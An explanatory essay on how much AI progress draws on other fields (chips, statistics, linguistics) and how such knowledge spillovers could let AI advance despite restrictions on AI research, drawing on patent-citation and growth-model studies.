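# How much AI progress depends on other fields, and what that means for restrictions on AI research

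## What are knowledge spillovers, and why might they weaken a restriction on AI research?

A knowledge spillover is the benefit that research in one field or organisation gives to research elsewhere without full payment. Spillovers exist because knowledge is not used up when people use it. Any number of engineers can use the same equation at once, a property that Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty call "non-rival" in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*. Economists have tried to measure spillovers since at least 1979, mostly to explain economic growth. Spillovers also matter for laws that would slow artificial intelligence (AI), because AI improves partly through work in statistics, physics, materials science and chip-making that is done for other purposes. If a government told AI laboratories to stop their research, work in those other fields would continue, and some of the findings would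 still improve AI. How much they would improve it is hard to say, and the answer changes with what one means by "depending" on another field.

For example, when research stations in Iowa breed better corn for Iowa, harvests in neighbouring Nebraska may improve too, although Nebraska paid for none of the work. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, credits agricultural economists with confronting such spillovers early. If Nebraska closed its own stations, its harvests would probably keep improving as long as Iowa continued its research, but more slowly.

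The best-known case in AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed it to draw images for video games and films, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, use much the same arithmetic to learn from examples. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before they had a machine that could run them at a useful size. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them. In the 2000s, researchers tried GPUs. A Google team in 2012 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats; a year later another team managed the same task with two cores and four GPUs. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that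 GPUs gave a speed-up of 50 times or more, and credits the huge, competitive market for video games with driving down their price.

A strict economist would not call all of this a knowledge spillover. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, separate knowledge spillovers from "rent" spillovers, as does Griliches. A knowledge spillover occurs when a research team borrows another industry's ideas, and a rent spillover occurs when the team buys that industry's improved product for less than it is worth to them. The cheap GPU is mostly a rent spillover. The distinction matters for regulation because a government can stop a sale, but it has a much harder time keeping people from reading a statistician's published theorem.

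### Compute, algorithms and data

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names compute, algorithms and data as inputs that drive progress at the frontier of AI.

Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI systems. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The largest training runs, in which a model learns from data, had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, and the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Part of that growth comes from higher spending, and the rest comes from better price-performance, the computing power a chip delivers per dollar of its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks price-performance as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar, leaving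 out running costs such as electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and found that performance per dollar rose about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as a new generation of chips took over.

An algorithm, the procedure by which a model learns and computes, is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this efficiency in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, though the data are also consistent with anything from five to fourteen months. Earlier work they cite on image recognition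 found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match the best model of 2012.

Data means the text, images and artificially generated material from which models learn. Bengio and colleagues report that training sets have grown about 2.5 times a year. Careful selection can let developers train models on much less data.

Researchers combine improvements in chips and methods into one measure, effective compute, by multiplying compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months nearly triples efficiency each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow about fourteenfold a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) already used the idea, considering efficiency gains alongside Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and rising budgets.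 The measure is crude, though, because it doesn't distinguish between reducing the compute needed for abilities AI already has and producing new ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, acknowledges that algorithmic progress may do more of the former.

### Leakage and displacement

Most proposals to slow AI target either computing power or research. Compute controls limit access to AI chips, as American export rules do, or the size of training runs. Research restrictions forbid or supervise specified kinds of research, such as experiments on new training methods. Either can fail through leakage, which is AI progress that continues because it draws on inputs the restriction does not cover.

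Suppose a government caps every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and does nothing else. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every eight months, two years later a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute when the rule began. Suppose instead that the government freezes research on training methods without limiting compute. Chips would keep improving, and at 49 per cent a year, a laboratory with the same budget and methods could buy about 2.2 times as much compute after two years.

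Both calculations assume that the input a restriction doesn't cover keeps advancing at its old pace, which is doubtful for the cap on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes growth in compute and gains in algorithms as "tightly coupled". Its experiments suggest that improvements that work equally well at any model size account for only about a tenth of the total efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest helps only as models get bigger. If so, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the eightfold figure is too high by an unknown amount.

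A restriction can also fail through displacement, which happens when the restricted work moves to another place or another actor. For example, a company might train its model in a country without a cap, or researchers who may no longer do an experiment at home might take a job abroad and do it there. Displacement can be hard to tell from leakage. When a foreign laboratory publishes a better training method and developers at home adopt it, that is leakage if the laboratory would have done the work anyway, and displacement if the restriction caused the work to move there.

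Displacement and leakage need different remedies. Displacement shrinks as more countries sign on, and if every country adopted the rule, research would have nowhere left to move. Leakage from other fields would continue even under a worldwide agreement, since chip designers and mathematicians would still be at work, and stopping it would mean regulating people who have no particular interest in AI. AI's dependence on other fields therefore matters for leakage, while displacement depends on which countries join and how well they enforce the rule.

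### Citation share, growth share and essential inputs

The most direct way to measure that dependence is to look at what AI researchers cite. A backward citation is a reference that a patent or paper makes to earlier work. Researchers mostly choose the references in their own papers. A patent's references have a legal purpose, which is to identify the "prior art" on which the invention builds, and they can come from the inventor, the inventor's attorney or the examiner at the patent office. *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2016) reports an estimate that examiners insert two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent.

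Economists began using citations to track knowledge spillovers because they had no better measure. Paul Krugman complained in 1991 that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail", and two years later Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson answered that patent citations could serve as one. Jaffe and colleagues tested this by asking inventors how familiar they were with earlier patents that their own patent cited, and with a decoy from the same class and year that it did not cite. More than 80 per cent of respondents gave the decoy the lowest possible score. But just under half also rated their familiarity with the real citations as low, and nearly a third had not heard of the cited invention before the survey. Perhaps half of all citations reflected no spillover. A single citation is therefore weak evidence of a spillover, but totals between whole fields remain usable because much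 of the noise averages out.

AI patents are probably worse than average in this respect. In European patents on information technology, inventors supplied only 4 per cent of the citations, compared with more than 20 per cent in organic chemistry. By one American estimate, applicants for computer and electronics patents leave out between 25 and 42 per cent of the relevant earlier patents they know about.

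A field's citation share in AI is the fraction of AI's backward citations that go to that field. AI's self-citation share is the fraction that go to AI itself. (In the patent literature, "self-citation" usually means a firm citing its own patents.) A high self-citation share suggests that a field draws mainly on its own ideas. It is weak evidence of what the field buys, because a laboratory that buys GPUs to train its model usually has no reason to cite the engineers who designed them.

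Growth share, the part of the yearly rate of AI progress that comes from one input, measures contributions that citations miss. Because the inputs multiply, the calculation uses logarithms. If one input improves by a factor *a* each year and another by a factor *b*, the first input's share is ln *a* / (ln *a* + ln *b*). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate that the price of getting an AI model to a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming falls through hardware that improves about 1.3 times a year and algorithms that improve about threefold. Hardware's share of that fall is then roughly 19 per cent and the algorithms' share 81. Other measures of progress give other splits. For computer vision, Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 25 to 70 per cent for algorithms, 30 to 55 for compute and 10 to 30 for data. Because compute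 and algorithms are coupled, no split separates them entirely.

To get from "algorithms" back to the fields that feed them, economists use a knowledge production function. This is an equation that gives new knowledge in a field from its research effort and from existing knowledge in that field and others:

new knowledge in AI = F(research effort in AI, knowledge in AI, *w*₁*K*₁ + *w*₂*K*₂ + …)

Here each *K* is the stock of knowledge in some outside field, and each *w* is the fraction of it that AI researchers can effectively borrow. The weighted sum comes from Griliches, who used it to study the productivity of industries and admitted that the "distance" between fields, on which the weights depend, is very hard to define. Citations are one source for the weights. In 1979 Griliches suggested that the rate at which patents in different industries cite each other could show how close the industries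 are.

Neither share measures what would happen if an input disappeared. An input can have a small growth share and still be essential, meaning that there is no output without it. Electricity is the clearest example. AI papers seldom cite power engineering, so its citation share is close to zero, and its growth share is small too. Epoch AI models the full yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt. Running one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, and before any allowance for cooling, that costs about $0.7 million, or 8 per cent of the total. An invention that halved the price of electricity would therefore make the data centre about 4 per cent cheaper, and only once. Yet AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and none of them can run without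 that power.

Baqaee and Farhi note in *Research Agenda* that electricity production and Walmart each have sales of roughly 3 per cent of American GDP, but nobody would expect losing Walmart to do as much harm as losing electricity. Shares of cost or sales are a useful guide to the effects of small changes, but they can be badly misleading about large ones, such as an effective restriction on AI research.

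An input can be essential without being what holds progress back. Colmer, Lagakos and Shu accept that nearly all modern goods need electricity, but find that the electricity sector is not the "weak link" that keeps poor countries poor. A regulator can use an essential input to restrict AI only if it can withhold that input and developers have no substitute. Data centres have no substitute for electricity. Advanced AI chips are a less clear case, because older chips can do the same arithmetic, though more slowly and at a higher cost.

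## How much do technologies in general draw on other fields?

Inventors build mostly on work in their own field, but the share depends on how narrowly the fields are defined. In *Innovation, international R&D spillovers and the sectoral heterogeneity of knowledge flows*, Malerba, Mancusi and Montobbio (2013) sorted 685,471 European patent applications from six rich countries, including the United States and Japan, into 135 fields as narrow as lasers or integrated circuits. Excluding firms' citations to their own patents, they found that about 60 per cent of citations were to patents in the same field. The share was about 65 per cent in electronics and 53 per cent in chemicals. Patent examiners chose nearly all of these citations.

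The more narrowly fields are defined, the lower the share of citations that stay within a field. A memory chip patent that cites a processor patent cites outside its field if the two are classed separately, but not if both belong to "computing". Kim and Magee (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, studied 29 "technological domains", each a set of devices that do one job using one body of knowledge, such as LED lighting or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The American patents in these domains made 7.07 million citations between 1976 and 2013. About 30 per cent went to the same domain, 4 per cent to the other 28, and 66 per cent to patents outside all 29 domains.

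These inventors may have taken less than 70 per cent of their ideas from distant fields, because the 29 domains cover only a small part of technology and many of the outside patents may be close relatives that Kim and Magee's search missed. Their data are better evidence that the links between particular domains are weak. Depending on the period, only 2 to 9 per cent of the 406 possible pairs of domains cited each other more often than chance would predict. Computerised tomography (CT) scanners and MRI, the closest pair in 2009–13, cited each other 13 times as often as chance would predict, yet those citations made up little more than 1 per cent of the two domains' total. If other technologies are similar, each field draws a little from each of many outside sources, and a government would find it hard to cut them off one at a time.

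Basic science seems to draw less on other fields than technology does. In *Standing on Academic Shoulders*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004) concluded that citations are largely bounded by field. They studied 2.4 million papers in 12 broad fields, published by 110 leading American universities between 1981 and 1999. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of citations by the number there would have been if every paper in one field had cited every paper in the other. The result was about one in 100,000 within a field, and a tenth to a hundredth of that between fields. Only 32 of the 132 possible cross-field links differed significantly from zero. Mathematics and statistics, treated as one field, had no significant dependence on any other. Engineering was among the most dependent fields, and cited computer science at a fifth or more of the rate at which it cited itself.

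Their measure is a rate per pair of papers, though, so it can make a small field look more self-sufficient than it is. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers and its neighbour has 20,000, and the field cites each of the neighbour's papers a tenth as often as each of its own. Because the neighbour has 20 times as many papers, the field still cites it twice as often in total as it cites itself. Computer science, AI's parent discipline, had the fewest papers of the 12 fields, so the measure could greatly overstate its self-sufficiency.

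### A model of fields that grow together

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tried to measure how much faster a field grows because of what it borrows, which citation shares alone don't show. They used 9.83 million American patents from 1836 to 2017, with more than 91 million citations, and treated each of roughly 650 patent office classes as a field. For every year from 1947, when good citation records begin, they built a table of citation shares called *W*, in which *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of field *i*'s citations that went to field *j*. Each row adds up to 1, and *W*ᵢᵢ is field *i*'s self-citation share.

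Their knowledge production function is:

new knowledge in field *i* = *θ*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ^*α* × *K*₁^(*βW*ᵢ₁) × *K*₂^(*βW*ᵢ₂) × …

Here *R*ᵢ is research effort in field *i*, *K*ⱼ is the stock of knowledge in field *j*, and *θ*ᵢ is a constant for how easily field *i* yields results. A 1 per cent increase in research effort in field *i* raises new knowledge in that field by *α* per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in the knowledge stocks of all fields raises it by *β* per cent. The weights *W*ᵢⱼ, which are based on citations, divide *β* among the fields, so 1 per cent more knowledge in field *j* alone raises new knowledge in field *i* by *βW*ᵢⱼ per cent.

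Griliches added outside stocks of knowledge together, whereas this formula multiplies them. Every field with a citation share above zero therefore becomes an essential input, because a stock of zero would make the whole product zero. This result comes from the form of the equation and is little evidence that those fields are in fact essential. The formula makes the opposite error for a field that gets no citations, giving it no weight however much its products matter.

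Now suppose that research effort in field *i* grows at a steady yearly rate *λ*ᵢ. In the long run each stock of knowledge also settles to a steady growth rate, *g*ᵢ. For that rate to stay constant, new knowledge must grow exactly as fast as the stock it adds to. Since the inputs multiply, their growth rates add, each weighted by its exponent:

*g*ᵢ = *αλ*ᵢ + *β*(*W*ᵢ₁*g*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*g*₂ + …)

One term in the brackets is the field's own growth. Moving it to the left gives the form that Pichler and colleagues use:

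*g*ᵢ = [*αλ*ᵢ + *β* × (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ over all other fields)] / (1 − *βW*ᵢᵢ)

They illustrate it with two fields, setting *α* and *β* to 0.5 and letting research effort grow by 2 per cent a year in field 1 and 5 per cent in field 2. If each field cites only itself, its growth rate is *αλ*/(1 − *β*), which here is simply *λ*, so the fields grow at 2 and 5 per cent. If each gives half its citations to the other, every entry in *W* is 0.5, and the equations in per cent are:

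*g*₁ = 1 + 0.25(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

*g*₂ = 2.5 + 0.25(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

Adding them shows that the two rates sum to 7, so field 1 grows at 2.75 per cent and field 2 at 4.25. Field 1 gains from drawing on the faster field, while field 2 loses because half the knowledge it builds on now grows more slowly than its own. If field 1 doubles the growth of its research effort to 4 per cent, the rates become 4.25 and 4.75 per cent, so field 2 gains half a percentage point without changing its own research. The same equation gives the growth of a field whose own research effort stays constant while its neighbours' keeps rising.

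Pichler and colleagues estimated *β* by fitting the equation to the growth of patent counts. They found 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. These values are high, since growth would speed up without limit if *β* were above 1. Suppose a field gives 60 per cent of its citations to itself, as in the European data, and every other field grows one percentage point faster. With *β* at 0.85, the field grows 0.34/0.49, or about 0.7 points, faster. With *β* at 0.94, it grows almost 0.9 points faster. Other fields get 40 per cent of the citations but have around twice that effect on growth, because their knowledge also enlarges the field's own stock, on which later research builds. So even in a model that takes its weights straight from citations, the share of a field's citations that go to other fields can be very different from the share of its growth that depends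 on them.

The estimates of *β* may well be too high. The fitted equation has a constant for each field but none for each year, so a boom in all patenting, perhaps after a change in the law, would look the same as spillovers between all fields. But a general boom cannot fully explain the estimates, because within a single period, fields whose sources grew quickly also outgrew other fields. When Pichler and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation links 1,000 times, that correlation stayed near zero.

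They also used data up to 2002 to forecast each field's patents for 2003 to 2017, and compared the model's errors with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical model that uses only a field's own past. When the network model also had the neighbours' actual growth after 2002, its errors were smaller than ARIMA's by 28 per cent of the true patent count on average. However, a forecaster would not have that information, which also reflects how patenting in general fared in those years. The gain using only data up to 2002 was about 20 per cent, which is a fairer figure. Results varied a lot between fields, with the network model beating ARIMA in 63 per cent of them and doing significantly worse in 18 per cent.

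The model also keeps the list of fields fixed, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the emergence of breakthrough technologies. This limitation matters particularly for AI.

### Effects within and across fields

Pichler's equation assumes that a citation to a distant field carries as much useful knowledge as a citation within the same field. Malerba and colleagues let the effects differ. For 1980 to 2000, they related each field's accumulated patents separately to research spending on the same field and on other fields, both at home and abroad. They weighted outside spending by citations. The table gives the estimated elasticities, meaning the percentage rise in a field's accumulated knowledge associated with a 1 per cent rise in each source of spending. Estimates marked "n.s." do not differ significantly from zero.

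| Industry | Own field, at home | Other fields, at home | Same field, abroad | Other fields, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.066 | 1.127 | 0.157 | 0.484 |
| Chemicals | 0.100 | 1.995 | 0.040 (n.s.) | 0.770 |
| Electronics | 0.033 | 0.096 (n.s.) | 0.184 | −0.023 (n.s.) |
| Machinery | 0.026 | 1.360 | 0.715 | 0.190 (weak) |

In the sample as a whole, research in other fields had larger effects than research in the same field, even though most citations were to work in the same field. This may be partly because research spending was available only for 25 broad industries. Neighbouring fields within an industry therefore share one spending figure, which makes it harder to separate the effects of a field's own research from those of other fields. For the same reason, the estimates are more useful for comparison with each other than as absolute sizes.

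Electronics, the industry closest to AI hardware, is the exception. Research in other fields, whether domestic or foreign, had no clear effect there, but foreign research in the same field did. The uncertainty range for the domestic cross-field estimate is about −0.16 to 0.35, which is consistent with a modest effect but not with one close to that in chemicals. This is some evidence that progress in electronics depends less on outside research than progress in other industries does. But the evidence is old and has little bearing on software or mathematics, which were not among the 135 fields.

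Citations may also miss part of what passes between fields. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) measured how close 128 sectors are by comparing the wording of 6.5 million American patent abstracts, and found a larger effect of interdependence than citation-based measures do. A burst of invention in neighbouring sectors raised a sector's own output within about five years, and then the effect faded. A better-connected position in the network took more than five years to help, but its benefit lasted longer.

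Some fields supply far more knowledge than others. Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, built a network of 131 technology classes from the citations in 36 million patents worldwide. They gave each class an "innovation centrality" score, which is high when other high-scoring classes cite it. In their growth model, the scores are also the shares of research effort that would make the economy grow fastest in the long run. Medical science ranks first, followed by computing and then basic electric elements, which include semiconductors. Under this allocation, the top class would get about ten times as much research as the twentieth. If the model is right, restricting research in computing or semiconductors would slow growth in many fields besides AI.

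Liu and Ma also compared the citation network with what industries buy from each other. In the ten countries with the most patents, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. A sector's citations are therefore a poor guide to what it buys, such as the GPUs that AI laboratories buy.

The welfare figures from such models deserve less trust than the rankings. Liu and Ma estimate that the United States would gain about 8 per cent of consumption by dividing research ideally among fields. In an earlier version of the paper (Liu and Ma 2021, revised 2022), they estimated a gain of more than 28 per cent from merely matching Japan's efficiency.

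Triulzi, Alstott and Magee studied how fast technologies improve, which patent counts do not measure, using 30 technologies with long performance records. They scored patents by how often they lie on the chains of citations that connect other patents, and adjusted the scores for a patent's age and field. The average score of the patents that a technology cites had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of its yearly improvement rate, which accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation between the technologies.

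Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) extended the method in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, this time scoring each technology's own patents three years after grant. Leaving aside a correction for working in logarithms, their fitted equation is:

yearly improvement rate = e^(6.22*X* − 4.97)

Here *X* is the average centrality score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 gives improvement of about 15 per cent a year, and 0.6 gives about 29 per cent. The method has been used to estimate rates for 1,757 domains, which contain 97 per cent of American patents. The estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for managing client-server networks. The fastest domains are mostly software, but researchers have rarely measured software's performance over long periods. The estimates for software, and so for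 much of AI, therefore come from a line fitted to other kinds of technology.

### Do fields help each other, or only rise together?

Fields that cite each other might grow together because of a shared cause, even if they don't draw on each other's knowledge. When smartphone sales took off, makers of batteries, screens and radio chips all had reason to invent more. A scientific discovery can also open opportunities in several related fields at once. Pichler's shuffling test accounts for causes that affect all technologies equally, but a cause shared by a cluster of neighbouring fields would still produce the correlation.

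The link between centrality and improvement has the same problem, and the causation could also be reversed. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies citing central patents may improve faster because they receive more spillovers, but also that inventors elsewhere may use a technology more because it is improving fast. The spread of GPUs from games to AI fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

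Liu and Ma address the shared-cause problem most directly. They started from work by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr. According to Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues, that work found that earlier invention in the fields a sector draws on explains 14 per cent of the variation in its patenting. For 95 American sectors, Liu and Ma measured "upstream" knowledge, meaning the past ten years of patents in the sectors that each one cites. After controlling for each sector's own research spending and for fixed differences between sectors and between years, they found that one per cent more upstream knowledge was associated with about 0.56 per cent more patents.

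They then checked whether the effect ran in one direction. If a sector learns from the "upstream" sectors it cites, its patenting should follow theirs but not that of the "downstream" sectors that cite it. A shared boom would make its patenting track both. With both measures in the regression, the upstream estimate was 0.605 and the downstream estimate was −0.112, which is not significantly different from zero. Given its uncertainty, the downstream effect could be as high as about 0.19, still well below the upstream estimate. Patents in the sectors' suppliers did not have a significant effect either.

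The direction test is good evidence against a boom that reaches every sector at once, but weaker evidence against one that arrives in stages. If chip makers respond to new demand a few years before device makers do, chips will seem to cause the later inventions. To deal with this, Liu and Ma used changes in tax rules. American states tax research differently, and sectors do their research in different states, so changes in tax credits affect the cost of research more in some sectors than in others. Liu and Ma predicted each sector's patents from these costs and used only the predicted part to measure upstream knowledge. A surge in smartphone sales should not affect these predictions.

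The tax-based estimate is 0.58, close to the original 0.56. If shared demand had been inflating the original figure, we would expect the tax-based one to be lower. However, the tax-based estimate is much less precise, with plausible values from about 0.06 to 1.1. Tax changes are also an imperfect experiment, because related industries often cluster in the same states and one tax cut can help several of them at once. Liu and Ma reduce this problem by controlling for each sector's own research spending. The same analysis across countries found smaller effects, 0.16 without the tax method and 0.23 with it.

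*Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) estimates how public research affects firms' productivity, using the large swings in American federal research budgets that followed wars, the space race and the 1973 oil shock. When an agency's budget grew, more new research became available to firms whose technologies overlapped with the agency's. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's exposure to public research raised its productivity by 0.14 to 0.21 per cent. The government set these budgets for geopolitical reasons, so rising demand for a firm's products is unlikely to explain the gain.

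Dyèvre's other design relies on the patent office assigning applications to examiners more or less at random. Some examiners approve far more than others, so the number of patents a firm's technological neighbours obtain depends partly on chance. With this method, spillovers from publicly funded research were about three times as strong as those from private research. Both designs cover only large, publicly listed firms. They support the claim that spillovers exist, but because they measure exposure by technological overlap, they don't show how far spillovers reach between unrelated fields.

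The clearest figure on that point comes from medical research. Dyèvre reports that Azoulay and colleagues used quirks in the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate that an extra $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the medical area the grant targeted and 2.2 in other areas. That puts about 60 per cent of the additional patents outside the funded area, though many of those may still have been medical patents. The estimate also measures how much a field contributes to others, whereas a restriction on AI research raises the question of how much a field draws on others.

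## What do AI papers and patents cite from outside AI?

AI researchers mostly cite computer science. How self-sufficient this makes AI depends on where one draws the line between AI and the rest of computer science. For patents, there is no agreed list of which inventions count as AI.

### Papers on language

The most detailed count covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and that led to today's chatbots. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced about 3.1 million references in 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP conference papers. A program sorted the cited papers into 23 broad fields by their titles and abstracts, with 86 per cent accuracy. Computer science received 81.8 per cent of the references, linguistics 7.6 per cent, mathematics 2.8 per cent, psychology 2.6 per cent and sociology 1.0 per cent.

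That works out to about 41 references per paper, of which roughly 33 are to computer science, three to linguistics, and one each to mathematics and psychology. These figures are approximate because a cited paper in two fields counted toward both.

NLP papers used to cite more work from outside computer science. About 54 per cent of their references went to computer science in 1990, compared with 83 per cent in 2020. Part of the change comes from the growth of NLP itself, since a bigger field has more of its own work to cite. The share of references going to other NLP papers rose from one in twenty in 1980 to one in five in 2000 and two in five in 2020.

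Excluding those self-citations gives a rough idea of whether NLP also turned away from other disciplines. By this estimate, about half of NLP's references to work outside NLP in 1990 went to fields other than computer science, compared with a little over a quarter in 2020. This assumes that NLP's self-citation share in 1990 was about 12 per cent, midway between the figures for 1980 and 2000, and that all NLP papers count as computer science. So NLP researchers still cite a good deal of work from outside NLP, but an increasing share of it is by other computer scientists.

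Linguistics fell from 60 per cent of NLP papers' references outside computer science in 2000 to 27 per cent in 2020, while the shares of mathematics and psychology rose. Wahle and colleagues attribute the rise of mathematics to deep learning, which relies on it heavily. They also found that the most cited NLP papers tended to have more varied reference lists than the rest until 2000, but less varied ones in the 2010s. If heavily cited papers are the ones that move the field forward, its recent progress has depended less on distant disciplines than the averages suggest.

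To sum up the variety of a field's citations in one number, Wahle and colleagues used a diversity index:

index = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₂₃²)

Each *p* is the share of citations that goes to one of the 23 fields. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field, 0.5 if two fields get half each, and about 0.96 if all 23 get equal shares.

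According to the paper's abstract, the index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. But in the body of the paper, a fall from 0.59 to 0.31 describes the citations NLP receives from other fields. For the citations NLP makes, which show what it builds on, the reported fall is smaller, about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020.

The index for citations made also seems inconsistent with the shares. If 81.8 per cent of references go to one field, the index cannot exceed 1 − 0.818², or 0.33, yet Wahle and colleagues report 0.57 for the whole period. They may have calculated it on a different grouping of papers. The direction of the change is clear from the shares alone, and they are safer to use than the index.

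### Other branches of AI

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, looked at more of AI and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, covering general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP, and web search, and conclude that these subfields have come to rely more on outside disciplines. They also report that 30 per cent of machine learning's citations go to "statistical disciplines" and that engineering supplies more than 40 per cent of what computer vision takes in.

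These percentages are probably shares of a smaller total than Wahle's. Li and colleagues don't say what they divided by, but the figures describe a diagram of flows between the five subfields and external fields, so the 30 per cent is probably a share of only the references to work outside AI. If half of machine learning's references were to work outside AI, 15 per cent of all its references would be to statistics.

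The subject labels are also a problem. The engineering that computer vision draws on includes signal processing, which is plausible, but also aerospace engineering and computational mechanics, the simulation of forces in solids and fluids. Li and colleagues also name computational mechanics as a main partner of web search research, which is hard to believe because search engines have little obvious use for such simulations. More likely, OpenAlex, the database that supplied the labels, files some computing topics under engineering, though Li and colleagues don't discuss this. If so, the 40 per cent overstates how much computer vision draws on engineering, by an unknown amount.

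Li and colleagues' paper also doesn't show how much of the 30 per cent is physics rather than statistics, because the "statistical disciplines" include a category called Statistical and Nonlinear Physics and the paper gives only the combined figure.

The claim that outside reliance has grown is weaker still. Li and colleagues measured the variety of each paper's references with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

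Like Wahle's index, this measure is 0 when all references fall in one category and rises as they spread out. Machine learning averaged about 1.9 and the other subfields about 1.5. With natural logarithms, a reference list spread evenly over nearly seven categories would score 1.9, and one spread evenly over four or five would score about 1.5. But the categories are narrow and computing covers several of them, so a paper can score well above zero without citing anything outside computing. By this measure, Li and colleagues write, the subfields' breadth remained "largely unchanged over time".

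The growth they report comes from another calculation, which divides the number of citations between two subfields by the number expected if citations fell at random in proportion to the subfields' size. Within general AI, this ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4 over the period, while within computer vision it rose from 4.1 to 6.2. But the calculation compares only the five branches of AI with each other, so it isn't evidence that AI relies more on physics or statistics than it did in 2000. General AI's fall to 0.4 means that its researchers ended up citing their own branch less than its size would predict, and they may be citing another branch of AI instead. The ratio for citations from NLP to machine learning, for example, rose from 0.6 to 1.1.

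The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both find that NLP's outside sources are mainly linguistics and psychology. Wahle and colleagues treat computer science as a single field and find a long decline in borrowing from outside it. Li and colleagues start later, split computing into parts, and find little change. Their results also suggest that NLP is a poor guide to AI as a whole, because machine learning, which supplies methods to the other branches, draws on a wider range of fields, especially statistics.

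They also found that statisticians cite machine learning much less than machine learning researchers cite statistics. If that is right, a restriction on AI research would have little effect on statisticians, who could keep publishing methods that machine learning researchers use.

The fields that AI research draws on have changed a great deal since 1950. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which uses a large database of academic papers, finds that early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. The results for geography and art are surprising, and a handful of unusual or mislabelled references could produce them when a field has few papers. The move away from the study of the mind is more plausible. *evolution of AI*,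 co-author Rahwan's summary of the research, mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science".

### Is the rest of computer science outside AI?

In 2020, between 17 and 60 per cent of the references in NLP papers went outside AI. The low figure counts all of computer science as AI, and the high one counts only NLP. Even on that narrow definition, 60 per cent is an upper limit, because Wahle and colleagues counted a paper as NLP only if it was in the ACL Anthology, so some references they counted as outside NLP must have gone to NLP papers published elsewhere.

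Their own breakdown of computer science doesn't narrow the range much. Of the references to computer science, 11.1 per cent went to machine learning, 27.0 per cent to the rest of AI, and 11.5 per cent to information retrieval, the study of how to search large collections. Machine learning and the rest of AI together make up about 31 per cent of all references. NLP alone received a larger share in 2020, so the program that sorted computer science into subfields must have put many NLP papers in other subfields.

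Others draw the boundary of AI quite differently. *Fragmentation of AI research*, an analysis by Digital Science, a company that sells research data, counts bioinformatics, numerical mathematics and computational chemistry among the AI-related fields. By that definition, an AI paper's citation of work in numerical mathematics is not a citation from outside AI.

For leakage, the definition of AI that matters is the one in the law. A ban on experiments with new training methods would presumably leave people free to improve databases, search engines and ways of splitting a calculation among many machines. That work would count as outside AI, so the outside share would be nearer 60 per cent than 17. To bring the share down to 17 per cent, the law would have to cover most of computer science, which no government is likely to attempt.

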